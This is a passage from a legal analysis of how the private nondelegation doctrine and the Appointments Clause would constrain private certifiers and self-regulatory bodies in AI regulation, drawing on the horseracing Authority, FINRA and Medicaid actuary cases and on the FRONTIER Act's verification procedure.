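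In June 2025 the Supreme Court treated private nondelegation as a separate doctrine with its own test. It wrote that a law violates the doctrine when it "allows non-governmental entities to govern", and that the ordinary nondelegation doctrine works on a different axis. This is hard to reconcile with Volokh's claim that the category is empty. But the Court did not say which clause of the Constitution the doctrine comes from. Because it upheld the program, it also did not have to say what happens when a private body has clear statutory guidance and no conflict of interest, but no supervisor.

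Duncan gives a practical reason to keep a separate rule. In the HISA case, a Texas racetrack warned that Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by giving executive power to an existing private corporation. Duncan held that the Clause did not cover the Authority's directors, because Congress had not created the corporation and the government did not choose its board. He relied on the private nondelegation doctrine to close the loophole. Volokh's system can close it too, but only if the Appointments Clause covers people in private organizations who exercise significant federal power. The Justice Department's 2007 opinion on officers took that position, and Duncan replied that only the Supreme Court could adopt it in place of the test the Court applied to Amtrak.

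The disagreement would matter for the quarterly standard if Congress required developers to follow "the current edition". Volokh accepts that such a clause can raise an Article I problem, but on his theory clear enough statutory goals could solve it. Outside authors who write a standard for their own purposes would not necessarily be exercising federal authority. Under the test courts now apply, the clause would probably fail, however precise the statute's goals, unless an agency could stop or change each new edition. An AI bill that adopts editions one at a time would satisfy both views.

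## Relying on private certifiers of AI models

A testing standard applies to every developer, but someone has to decide whether each model meets it. Private firms routinely make such judgments without using government power. If a bank won't buy an AI system until a security firm has examined it, the firm's verdict matters only because the bank chose to rely on it. A private firm's verdict starts to look like an exercise of federal power when federal law attaches a consequence to it, such as a ban on release or the loss of a legal right, and no official decides whether that consequence should apply.

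A private certifier's refusals are harder to defend constitutionally than its approvals. An official who signs every approval can catch a certificate that a firm should not have given. But if a developer needs the certificate before it can apply to the official, the official never reviews a refusal. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court accepted a private company's figures because they had no effect until the agency approved them, whereas a refusal of this kind takes effect without anyone's approval.

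### Texas v. Rettig

The leading modern case on private certificates concerns Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. Most states pay private insurers a fixed monthly premium for each patient, and the federal government reimburses part of it only if the premium is "actuarially sound", meaning it covers the insurer's reasonable costs. A 2002 rule of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires an actuary to certify this. The actuary must meet the qualification standards of the American Academy of Actuaries and follow the practice standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, both of which are private bodies.

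In 2015 the Board published a standard under which an insurer's costs include government taxes and fees. The Affordable Care Act had imposed a tax on health insurers and exempted governments from it, but under the standard the states had to pay their insurers enough to cover the tax. Six states sued. A trial judge in Texas ruled that HHS had unlawfully given its power to private parties, and he ordered the federal government to pay the states more than $479 million.

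The Fifth Circuit reversed in *Texas v. Rettig*. Judge Haynes (2021) reasoned that an agency does not delegate authority when it makes its approval depend on an outsider's finding, if the finding is reasonably connected to the agency's decision. She added that the rule would be valid even if HHS had delegated authority, because HHS kept final review. HHS had accepted the Board's standards when it wrote the rule, and its own actuaries checked the data, assumptions and methods behind each certificate before it approved a contract.

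In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), the full Fifth Circuit voted 11–5 against rehearing the case. Writing for the five dissenters, Judge James Ho pointed out that HHS looked at a contract only after an actuary had certified it. If the actuary refused, he wrote, the agency's review "ends before it ever begins". Haynes had already responded to a similar objection by noting that every unmet condition prevents approval, so the objection's logic would turn every outside condition into a delegation.

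Ho's argument is stronger. In the earlier cases he discusses, the outsider had its own authority, such as a town whose permit a driver needed anyway to reach federal land, whereas the actuaries had authority only because HHS gave it to them. A state could presumably look for a more agreeable actuary, but every qualified actuary had to follow standards set by the same Board.

In March 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Alito (2022), in *Texas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, called the choice of actuarial standards "essentially a legislative determination" and wrote that this choice had cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. He "reluctantly" agreed that the Court should not hear the case, because Congress had repealed the tax and the states might have sued too late. Haynes, unlike Alito, thought that premiums had always had to cover taxes, in which case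 the 2015 standard changed nothing.

*Rettig* binds only the federal courts within the Fifth Circuit, and three Justices have criticized the result, so an AI regulator should not depend on it. Ho's other main objection was that Congress had never authorized HHS to give private actuaries this job. He relied on a 2004 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., presumed that an agency may not hand its decisions to outsiders unless Congress clearly lets it. If the Commerce Department required a private certificate for every frontier model by regulation alone, developers would raise the same objection. Congress can remove that objection by writing the certifiers' role into the statute.

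The government's best Supreme Court precedent for a private veto is *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). The Court upheld a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture require federal inspection at a tobacco auction market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. But a no vote kept regulation away from the growers' own market, whereas an AI certifier's refusal to certify a model would restrict someone else.

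### Certifiers that federal agencies already use

Federal agencies have relied on private certifiers for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets private doctors issue medical certificates to pilots and lets engineers who work for aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their employers' designs. By statute, anyone affected by such a decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it. The FAA can also reopen a decision on its own, must reverse one that it finds unreasonable or unwarranted, and may withdraw a private person's authority at any time for any reason. This is the best existing model for a drafter worried about the private nondelegation doctrine.

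Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed their noses down. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and investigators found that FAA staff had an incomplete understanding of the software. The FAA had the legal power to overrule Boeing's engineers, but its staff needed to understand the software well enough to know when to use that power. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work for manufacturers.

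Medicare, the federal health program for older people, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety conditions. A hospital counts as meeting them if an approved private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, has accredited it, though the government can still send its own inspectors. A hospital that fails accreditation, or doesn't want it, can ask for a government inspection instead.

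The patients in *Cospito v. Heckler* (1984) had lost federal benefits after the Joint Commission's predecessor withdrew accreditation from their New Jersey psychiatric hospital. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected their claim that Congress had delegated power to a private group, because it read the law as letting the Secretary of Health and Human Services review everything the accreditor did.

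With a few exceptions, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use electrical equipment tested by a laboratory that OSHA recognizes. These laboratories, of which Underwriters Laboratories is the best known, must be independent of the manufacturers. OSHA audits them and can withdraw its recognition. It does not hear appeals from a manufacturer whose product failed, but the manufacturer can go to another laboratory.

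The FCC authorizes private bodies to certify that radio devices such as phones and wireless routers meet its technical rules. These bodies may not waive a rule, and the FCC can review anything they do.

| Certifier | What the certificate allows | If the certifier refuses | If the certifier wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation designee | Flying, or using a design | The FAA can reverse the refusal | The FAA can reverse the approval |
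| Hospital accreditor | Medicare payment without a routine government inspection | The hospital can ask for a government inspection | The government can inspect and withdraw the hospital's status |
| Workplace testing laboratory | Use of the equipment at work | Another laboratory can test the product | OSHA can act against the laboratory |
| Radio certification body | Sale of the device | The FCC can review the refusal | The FCC can review the approval |

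The workplace program gives officials the least control over individual verdicts, and it would be the riskiest to copy for AI. It works because laboratories mostly check products against detailed written tests, such as whether insulation withstands a given voltage, so competent laboratories should get the same result. Evaluating an AI model takes more judgment, and competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether its safeguards are good enough. Developers would therefore have a greater need for an official who can correct the certifier's verdict.

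### The FRONTIER Act's verification procedure

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a license as an independent verification organization (IVO) submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and who would do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate. An official therefore approves the methods before any IVO uses them, as the coal commission in *Adkins* approved prices that the producers had proposed.

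A licensed IVO assesses whether a "very large" developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Catastrophic risk here means a material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An IVO must compare, for example, a model's value to drug research with the chance that it helps someone make a pathogen. This is a choice about how much danger the public should accept, which is much further from technical fact-finding than an electrical test is.

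The Under Secretary can narrow that choice through regulations that set minimum requirements for assessments. The July text does not require the regulations to state how much weight an IVO should give to benefits, so two IVOs could apply quite different standards to similar models.

An IVO must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. After an adverse finding, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommended fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

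The developer doesn't clearly have to make the fixes an IVO recommends. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing the IVO access or skipping a required filing, but ignoring a recommendation is not a listed violation. An adverse finding mainly brings bad publicity and the attention of officials. If an IVO reports that a company is breaking its own published safety framework, the company could be fined under another section, but only after the Attorney General or a state attorney general sued and a court decided the question for itself.

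If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether to suspend the model. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C.

The developer has no comparable way to appeal the IVO's report. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding and can revoke the license of an IVO that does poor work, but has no express power to change or withdraw a finding. The developer can only publish its disagreement, or perhaps hire a different IVO next time.

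| Step | Who decides | Does it satisfy the subordination rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing an IVO and approving its methods | Under Secretary | Yes. An official makes the decision. |
| Demanding documents and access | IVO, with fines that only a court can impose | Probably. A court decides whether the request was reasonably necessary. |
| Finding that safeguards are inadequate | IVO | Yes, while the finding is only a report. |
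| Recommending fixes | IVO | Yes, unless regulations make the fixes compulsory. |
| Suspending a model | Secretary | Yes. The Secretary must make a separate finding. |

The entry on fixes depends on an ambiguous line, which requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The line is in a list of rules for IVOs, so it may refer only to an IVO correcting its own work. But another provision refers to "corrective action obligations" that apply to a developer's internal use of its models, which suggests that the drafters expected developers to have such obligations. A rule requiring a developer to do whatever its IVO recommended would bind the developer to recommendations that no official had reviewed.

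The other weak point is the duty to hire an IVO. The duty begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO with room for clients, but the text has no grace period for a developer whose IVO later resigns or loses its license. If the few licensed firms all turned a developer away, the developer would owe up to $1 million a day because private companies had declined its business. A court might excuse the developer, but the statute should not leave that to the courts. A short addition would fix both problems.

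> (1) An IVO's finding or recommendation has no legal effect unless the Under Secretary adopts it. (2) A developer may ask the Under Secretary to review a finding. The Under Secretary shall consider the question afresh and may change or reject the finding. (3) If no IVO will accept a developer as a client, the Under Secretary shall assign an IVO or carry out the assessment, and the developer owes no penalty in the meantime.

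The second sentence of the addition requires government staff who can redo an IVO's work. CAISI could supply them with enough money. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the FRONTIER Act, notes that an earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029. He wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical ability even if CAISI never regulates anyone.

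King also expects competition to keep IVOs rigorous, since an IVO can lose its license for biased or shoddy work. It risks the same penalty if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it flagged the problem and recommended adequate fixes. This gives an IVO a reason to report every doubt. But developers choose and pay their IVOs, which creates commercial pressure to report less. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes this arrangement.

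### Voluntary certificates and required ones

Some proposals would make certification voluntary but reward developers that get it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that a government commission license several competing private bodies. Each would write its own safety standards and audit the developers that opt in. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits (claims for injury or damage) over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless its own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw a developer's immunity, and the commission could revoke the body's license, which would end immunity for all the developers it had certified.

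A developer would have trouble objecting to this scheme, because it can decline to join and remain under ordinary tort law. Victims, however, can lose the right to sue the developer without ever opting in. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to empty a woman's bank account, and she believes the developer was careless. She can't sue the developer, because a private body decided that its practices were good enough. If the scheme were federal, she would be the obvious person to raise a private nondelegation claim.

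The government would reply that Congress chose to limit her claim and made the limit depend on the certificate. Congress can change tort law for national industries, so this answer has some force. It is weaker when private bodies write the standards as well as apply them. Under Ball's proposal, the commission would mainly judge whether applicants are technically able to certify developers, and it would not have broad power to make rules. Judging by the horseracing cases, courts would want the commission to be able to reject or change a standard.

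One of Ball's alternatives largely avoids the problem. The certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victim could rebut with evidence. A judge or jury would then decide, and the private certifier's verdict would only be strong evidence. Ball prefers full immunity because some developers might not join for less protection.

A federal version of Ball's commission would also have to choose its members differently. He wants Congress to appoint some of them, but the Appointments Clause does not let Congress appoint people who grant and revoke licenses.

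Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, describes a similar voluntary system in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. The government would set safety goals, and IVOs would work out technical criteria for measuring them. The certificate would be a seal of approval, and legislators could decide whether to add tort protection. Without that protection, the seal would have little or no legal effect and would raise hardly any constitutional question.

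Fathom has since taken a stricter line on the gravest risks. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It also compares who could stop a dangerous model under three recent proposals. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let attorneys general ask a court for an order, Anthropic's framework would let the government block a release, and OpenAI's blueprint would give the government only an advisory role. None would let the evaluator block a release on its own authority.

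A law that required a certificate before release could accidentally give the evaluator the power to block a model. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would use independent verification organizations (IVOs), will need careful wording to avoid this. If a developer may apply for approval only after an IVO has certified its model, an IVO's refusal will keep the application from the official who is supposed to decide it. The official should receive every report, favorable or not, and be able to approve a model that the IVO rejected. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes something close to this. Private testers would report to CAISI, which would inform binding decisions but not make them.

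An appeal that takes six months may be of little use to a company whose model will be out of date by then. If a certificate is required, the statute should therefore set a short deadline for the official's decision and state what happens if the official misses it.

| Design | Who could complain | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Seal of approval with no legal effect | Hardly anyone | None needed under these doctrines |
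| Certificate that creates a rebuttable presumption | A victim, but weakly | A court makes the decision |
| Certificate that gives immunity | A victim who can no longer sue | An official can reject standards and withdraw certificates |
| Certificate required before release | A developer that an IVO refuses | A prompt appeal to an official who can approve the model |

### State laws

The federal Appointments Clause governs only officers of the United States, so it doesn't apply when a state sets up a board to license independent verification organizations. A state could let its legislature choose some of the board's members if the state constitution allows it. The federal private nondelegation doctrine also mostly doesn't apply to states, because it protects the powers that the Constitution gives to Congress and the President. The Supreme Court has long let states decide how to divide their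 own powers.

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), a Seattle ordinance required a charity to get written consent from two-thirds of nearby property owners before replacing its home for elderly poor people with a larger one. The Supreme Court struck down the consent requirement because the neighbors could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons and nobody could review their refusal. A state that barred the sale of any AI model without a certificate from an independent verification organization, and provided no appeal, would face a similar claim. The state could respond that a licensed expert applying stated criteria is very different from a neighbor who can refuse arbitrarily, but providing a right of appeal would be a better defense.

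State constitutions also impose limits, which vary widely. Texas has one of the clearest tests, which came from a dispute over a program to eradicate the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton. In 1993 the legislature authorized a private foundation run by cotton growers to carry out the program and to charge growers in zones where they had voted for it. Some growers refused to pay and sued.

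In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court ruled for the objecting growers. It held that courts should examine delegations to private entities more closely than delegations to public agencies, and listed eight questions for courts to ask. The legislature soon rewrote the law to give the state's agriculture commissioner more control, and the eradication program continued.

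The table applies the court's eight questions to an imagined Texas law that would let licensed IVOs decide whether a company may sell a frontier model in the state.

| Question from *Lewellen* | Likely answer for the IVO law |
|---|---|
| Can a state agency or court meaningfully review the private body's actions? | Only if the law provides an appeal |
| Do the people affected have a voice in the decisions? | Developers might, but the public probably would not |
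| Does the body only make rules, or also apply them to individuals? | It applies them to individual companies, which counts against the law |
| Does it have a financial or personal interest that conflicts with its public role? | Yes, if developers choose and pay their IVOs |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | No |
| Is its power narrow in duration, extent and subject? | Yes, if licenses expire and cover only listed dangers |
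| Does it have special qualifications? | Yes, and this is the main reason to use it |
| Did the legislature give it sufficient standards? | Not if the law only tells it to keep models "safe" |

Given these answers, a court could uphold the law or strike it down. A right of appeal to a state agency would probably do the most to save it, as state control did for the cotton program, and rules that keep an IVO financially independent would also help.

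No state has gone that far with IVOs. In 2026, Connecticut created a pilot program that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The pilot begins on July 1, 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI. Fathom describes the program as voluntary, with a market signal as the reward, so it should raise few delegation problems unless the legislature later attaches legal protection to the verifiers' findings.

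Virginia has only ordered a study of whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible, through the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026). If the commission recommends a framework, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires it to also examine a licensing scheme and whether a state agency could run that scheme.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers that concern outside verification of catastrophic risks. A state law that required an IVO's certificate for those risks would probably be barred. A voluntary certificate might be allowed, even if the state rewarded it with protection from lawsuits, because it imposes no duty. The federal limits on delegation would apply if a federal agency began to accept state-licensed IVOs' verdicts as its own.

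## Giving an industry body power to investigate and punish

A certifier only gives a verdict on a model, while a self-regulatory organization (SRO) like FINRA can also investigate its members, demand their records, fine them and expel them. Federal judges disagree about whether a private body may do these things without an official's prior approval. The disagreement has so far arisen mostly in cases about horseracing, but its outcome will largely determine what an AI version of FINRA could do.

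### How the horseracing Authority enforces its rules

Courts have accepted the Authority's role in writing racing rules since Congress let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rewrite them, but enforcement is a separate power. To take part in covered races, owners, trainers, jockeys and others must register with the Authority, agree to cooperate with its investigations and consent to searches. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act (HISA) also lets the Authority issue subpoenas, impose fines and suspensions, and sue in federal court for an order to stop a violation. In doping cases, another private organization, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, investigates, brings charges and decides them on the Authority's behalf.

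Anyone the Authority punishes can ask an FTC administrative law judge to decide the matter afresh, and then ask the commissioners to review the judge's decision. The FTC can also start either review itself. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the commissioners suspend it.

By June 3, 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. Duncan described a few of them. In one, a veterinarian had left two buckets of a banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators found them two weeks after the ban began, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the commissioners declined to review it. In another, the Authority fined a woman $55,000 and barred her from racing for four years. She appealed to the FTC but settled before its judge ruled.

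### The Fifth Circuit's objection

In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held, in an opinion by Judge Duncan, that these enforcement powers are unconstitutional in every application. He reasoned that investigating, searching, punishing and suing are all executive powers, so a private body may exercise them only if an agency can approve, reject or change what it does. Under HISA, the FTC cannot tell the Authority whom to investigate, charge or sue.

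The Authority's best answer was that the FTC can reverse any penalty. Duncan thought this review came too late. By the time the FTC looks at a case, the Authority may have searched a barn, taken records, brought a charge, held a hearing and imposed a fine that is already in force. A trainer who settles may never reach the FTC. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets. Even if the mayor reviewed the fines, people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

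The FTC can review the Authority's penalties, but HISA gives it no part in the Authority's decision to ask a federal court for an injunction, either before or after the Authority files the suit. Duncan contrasted this with the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud on the government's behalf but allows the government to take over the case, veto a settlement or have the suit dismissed.

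The Authority also argued that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to require approval in advance. Duncan answered that an agency cannot rewrite the division of labor that Congress enacted. Under HISA, the Authority "shall" have investigative and subpoena power and "may" sue. Congress knew how to give the Authority a smaller role, because for one kind of deceptive horse sale it lets the Authority only "recommend" that the FTC act. Duncan also cited a 2001 Supreme Court decision for the principle that an agency's rules have no bearing on whether Congress's delegation is constitutional.

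### The Sixth Circuit and the government

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had upheld the same powers on December 17, 2025. Oklahoma and the other challengers had brought a facial challenge, so they had to show that HISA could never operate lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court found one lawful use in the Authority's internal proceedings, because an FTC judge, and perhaps the commissioners, can review any penalty the Authority imposes. The court also thought that the FTC could limit investigations by rule, give suspects more procedural rights, or make the Authority ask permission before it enforces anything. It left other questions for a case about an actual enforcement action.

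The Justice Department takes the same view. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, gave the example of a rule that limits how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Authority watches the video of a race and penalizes the jockey, and an FTC judge then watches the same video and decides again. They argued that the Authority has only made a recommendation.

The example works best if the jockey's penalty takes effect only after the judge's decision, which HISA does not guarantee. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court stressed that the private company's figures had no legal or practical effect until the agency decided they should. A suspension that keeps a jockey out of races during an appeal clearly has an effect. The government could reply that the FTC judge can pause the penalty, but that is at the agency's discretion, and a private decision binds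 the jockey in the meantime.

Recent facts favor the government's argument that the FTC can fix HISA by rule. On December 19, 2025, the FTC approved a rule, proposed by the Authority, that requires the Authority to get the FTC's approval before issuing a subpoena or bringing a civil enforcement suit. Sauer and colleagues add that the Authority says it has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. Under Duncan's reasoning, the new rule would not save the Act, because Congress gave the Authority those powers without requiring the FTC's approval. The government replies that HISA expressly lets the FTC approve and change rules on "investigatory powers" and the enforcement of subpoenas, and that if the text is unclear, courts should choose the reading that keeps the Act valid.

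That reply is fairly strong. Duncan reads one part of the statute as fixing the Authority's powers and another as giving the FTC control over the rules for using them. But a rule requiring the Authority to get permission goes beyond procedure, and a later commission could repeal it.

The courts also differ on what a facial challenge requires. The Sixth Circuit asked whether any enforcement action could be lawful. Duncan held that the challengers were objecting to where Congress had placed the power, which is the same in every case. The Sixth Circuit's approach follows the usual test more closely, but Duncan's has some support in cases about the structure of government. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Supreme Court struck down the job protection of the audit oversight board's members without asking whether the board had sometimes behaved as the SEC wished.

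In 2024 an Eighth Circuit panel also rejected the challenge to enforcement. Judge Gruender dissented on that point and agreed with the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment and told the Eighth Circuit to reconsider in light of the FCC case. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by late August 2026, when the government described the Fifth and Sixth Circuits as the only appeals courts that had.

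### The petitions in the Supreme Court

Four petitions from these cases reached the Supreme Court in 2026.

| Number | Who is asking | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| 25-1325 | Oklahoma and others | Reversal of the Sixth Circuit on both rulemaking and enforcement |
| 26-199 | The Authority | Reversal of the Fifth Circuit on enforcement |
| 26-201 | The federal government | Reversal of the Fifth Circuit on enforcement |
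| 26-332 | Gulf Coast Racing | A ruling that the Appointments Clause covers the Authority |

The government asked the Court to hear the government's petition and the Authority's, and to hold Oklahoma's until it decides those two. It pointed out that the appeals courts agree about rulemaking and that only the Fifth Circuit has struck down the enforcement provisions. The first three petitions were still pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gulf Coast's was pending on September 12, when the website Supreme Court Report estimated its chance of a hearing at 28%, compared with about 4% for a typical petition from a party that pays the filing fee.

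In October 2024 the Justices suspended the Fifth Circuit's first ruling against the enforcement powers, which suggests that they take the dispute seriously. The stay kept the racing rules in force in most of the country (Hegarty, 2024, *U.S. Supreme Court grants stay, keeping HISA rules in place, for now*).

### What the SEC can do to FINRA

The Authority also defended its powers by pointing to FINRA, which has fined and expelled brokers for decades. Several appeals courts had upheld the securities law on which Congress modeled HISA. Duncan wrote that those decisions mostly concerned rulemaking and that none addressed a claim that FINRA exercises executive power. He then compared the SEC's powers over FINRA with the FTC's powers over the Authority. The table adds the two powers that both agencies have.

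| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Change the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
| Review its penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate violations itself | Yes | No |
| Issue subpoenas | Yes | No. HISA gives this power to the Authority. |
| Sue violators | Yes, and only the SEC can | No. HISA gives this power to the Authority. |
| Take over enforcement | Yes | No |
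| Remove members of the board | Yes, for cause | No. The board removes directors by a two-thirds vote. |
| End the private body's role | Yes | No. HISA names the Authority as the only such body. |

FINRA has less power than the Authority, which helps its legal position. It has no subpoena power, and in 2011 the federal appeals court in New York held that it could not go to court to collect its fines. Instead, it can expel a firm that ignores a demand for records, and almost every firm that trades securities for the public must be a member.

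The SEC's last three powers give it leverage because they make FINRA replaceable in principle. But the SEC would struggle to supervise more than 3,000 brokerage firms by itself, so a threat to dismiss FINRA is not very credible. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise, perhaps ten, but it would need staff who can evaluate frontier models. Without them, it could do little with its power to take over enforcement.

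The FTC cannot replace the Authority, even for poor performance, because only Congress can choose another body. An AI bill should therefore avoid naming one corporation as the regulator. Congress could instead let the agency recognize any qualified organization that applies, as the securities law does, and withdraw recognition later.

Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional. His comparison with HISA would not apply to a bill that copied all eight of the SEC's powers, but another court could still object to what FINRA does before the SEC gets involved.

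### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., raised that objection in 2024 in a case about Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage firm. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and securities. It ordered Alpine's expulsion and told the firm to stop the conduct in the meantime. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold. In 2023 FINRA's enforcement staff alleged that Alpine was violating the order to stop and started a faster proceeding to expel it.

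Alpine sued before that proceeding finished. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC suspends most penalties but not an expulsion. If FINRA had expelled it, Alpine would have had to close its business before the SEC decided whether FINRA was right.

In November 2024 the court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review had passed. Judge Patricia Millett concluded that Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation claim, because FINRA, a private body, could have put the company out of business before any government official had ruled on the merits. The SEC could choose to suspend an expulsion during an appeal, but the court did not consider that enough.

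The court let the proceeding itself continue. Alpine had also argued that FINRA's hearing officers must be appointed as federal officers, but the court held that going through the hearing would not cause the irreparable harm needed for an emergency order. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding. He thought FINRA exercises significant executive power when it investigates, prosecutes and judges companies that are legally required to join it, whatever the SEC does afterwards. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

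*Alpine* falls between the two horseracing decisions. It accepts, at least for now, that a private body may investigate and hold hearings first, which Duncan would not accept under HISA. But it is stricter than the Sixth Circuit about timing, because it requires review before the worst penalty takes effect. The ruling is limited because it came at an early stage of the case and concerned a penalty that would have ended the business.

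The clearest parallel in AI is expulsion from a body that every frontier developer must join. A refusal to pass a single model is a harder case, because the developer can keep selling its older models and so loses less than Alpine would have. But frontier models become outdated quickly, and a refusal that takes a year to reverse could use up most of a model's commercial life. A court could reasonably treat that as close to expulsion, and a frontier developer could easily afford to argue the point.

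### When a private body is really part of the government

The courts in all of these cases assumed that FINRA and the Authority are private. If either were part of the government, its board members would probably be officers who had not been properly appointed. Members of the Authority's board, for example, are chosen through its own nominating committee.

The test comes from the Amtrak cases. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), an artist sued because Amtrak refused to show his political billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak replied that the First Amendment did not apply to it because it was a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had founded Amtrak for public purposes and the government chose most of its board.

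The second case, decided in 2015, concerned a 2008 law that told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards for passenger trains together. Freight railroads own most of the track that Amtrak uses and could face investigations if its trains ran late. They argued that Congress had let a private company regulate its rivals, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling and sent the case back, holding that Amtrak counted as governmental for this purpose.

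Although Amtrak won, Justice Alito pointed out in a separate opinion that if Amtrak is governmental, its president also needs a valid appointment, and the other directors had chosen him. When the case went back, the appeals court struck the law down again in 2016. It found that Amtrak's financial interest made the scheme unfair, and that the arbitrator who would settle deadlocks between Amtrak and the railroad agency was an officer whom the Senate should have confirmed. In 2018 the court removed the arbitrator and upheld the rest of the law, because Amtrak could no longer set standards without the agency's consent.

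The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is the clearest example of a government body that is nominally private. Congress created it in 2002 as a nonprofit corporation and declared that it was not a federal agency. But the SEC appoints its five members, and in *Free Enterprise Fund* both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

### Gulf Coast Racing's argument

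Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racetrack company, argues that the Authority belongs in the same category as Amtrak and the audit board. The group that became the Authority incorporated in Delaware weeks before Congress passed HISA, and the Act names it as the sole regulator of a national industry. Gulf Coast's 2024 petition asked whether Congress can give a "purportedly private nonprofit" such power without proper appointments, according to SCOTUSblog's *Gulf Coast Racing, LLC v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc*.

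Applying *Lebron*, Duncan rejected the claim because the government had neither created the Authority nor chosen its directors, and because its founders had set it up as a private association to deal with doping and safety. Gulf Coast argued that *Lebron* was meant for corporations with no governmental power, and that judges should look at how long the directors serve and how much power they hold, as in *Buckley* and *Lucia*. Duncan answered that Amtrak itself had regulatory power, and that *Buckley* and *Lucia* concerned people who already worked in government.

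Gulf Coast has the stronger argument on substance. Under Duncan's approach, Congress can avoid the Appointments Clause if someone incorporates the private body a few weeks before the vote. Duncan answers that the private nondelegation doctrine would block any such attempt. That answer is convincing in the Fifth Circuit, which requires an agency's approval before a private body enforces anything, but weaker in the Sixth Circuit, where later review may be enough. A court that reads *Lebron* narrowly needs a strict nondelegation rule, because otherwise a private board can hold real enforcement power without satisfying either doctrine.

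The Reason Foundation's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*, a summary of its brief from the earlier round, urged the Court to decide the two issues together. Among the challengers, the horse owners' associations want a court to hold that the Authority is private and poorly supervised, and they called Gulf Coast's theory, that it is public and improperly appointed, "fundamentally incompatible" with theirs.

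Some courts already look beyond the *Lebron* factors. In 2016 Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Denver, wrote that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children counted as a governmental entity under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. The center is a private nonprofit, but federal law gives it many duties and special powers related to law enforcement. If the Supreme Court applied that approach to the Appointments Clause, an industry body with broad power to inspect AI companies would be at serious risk of being treated as governmental too.

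### The price of more official control

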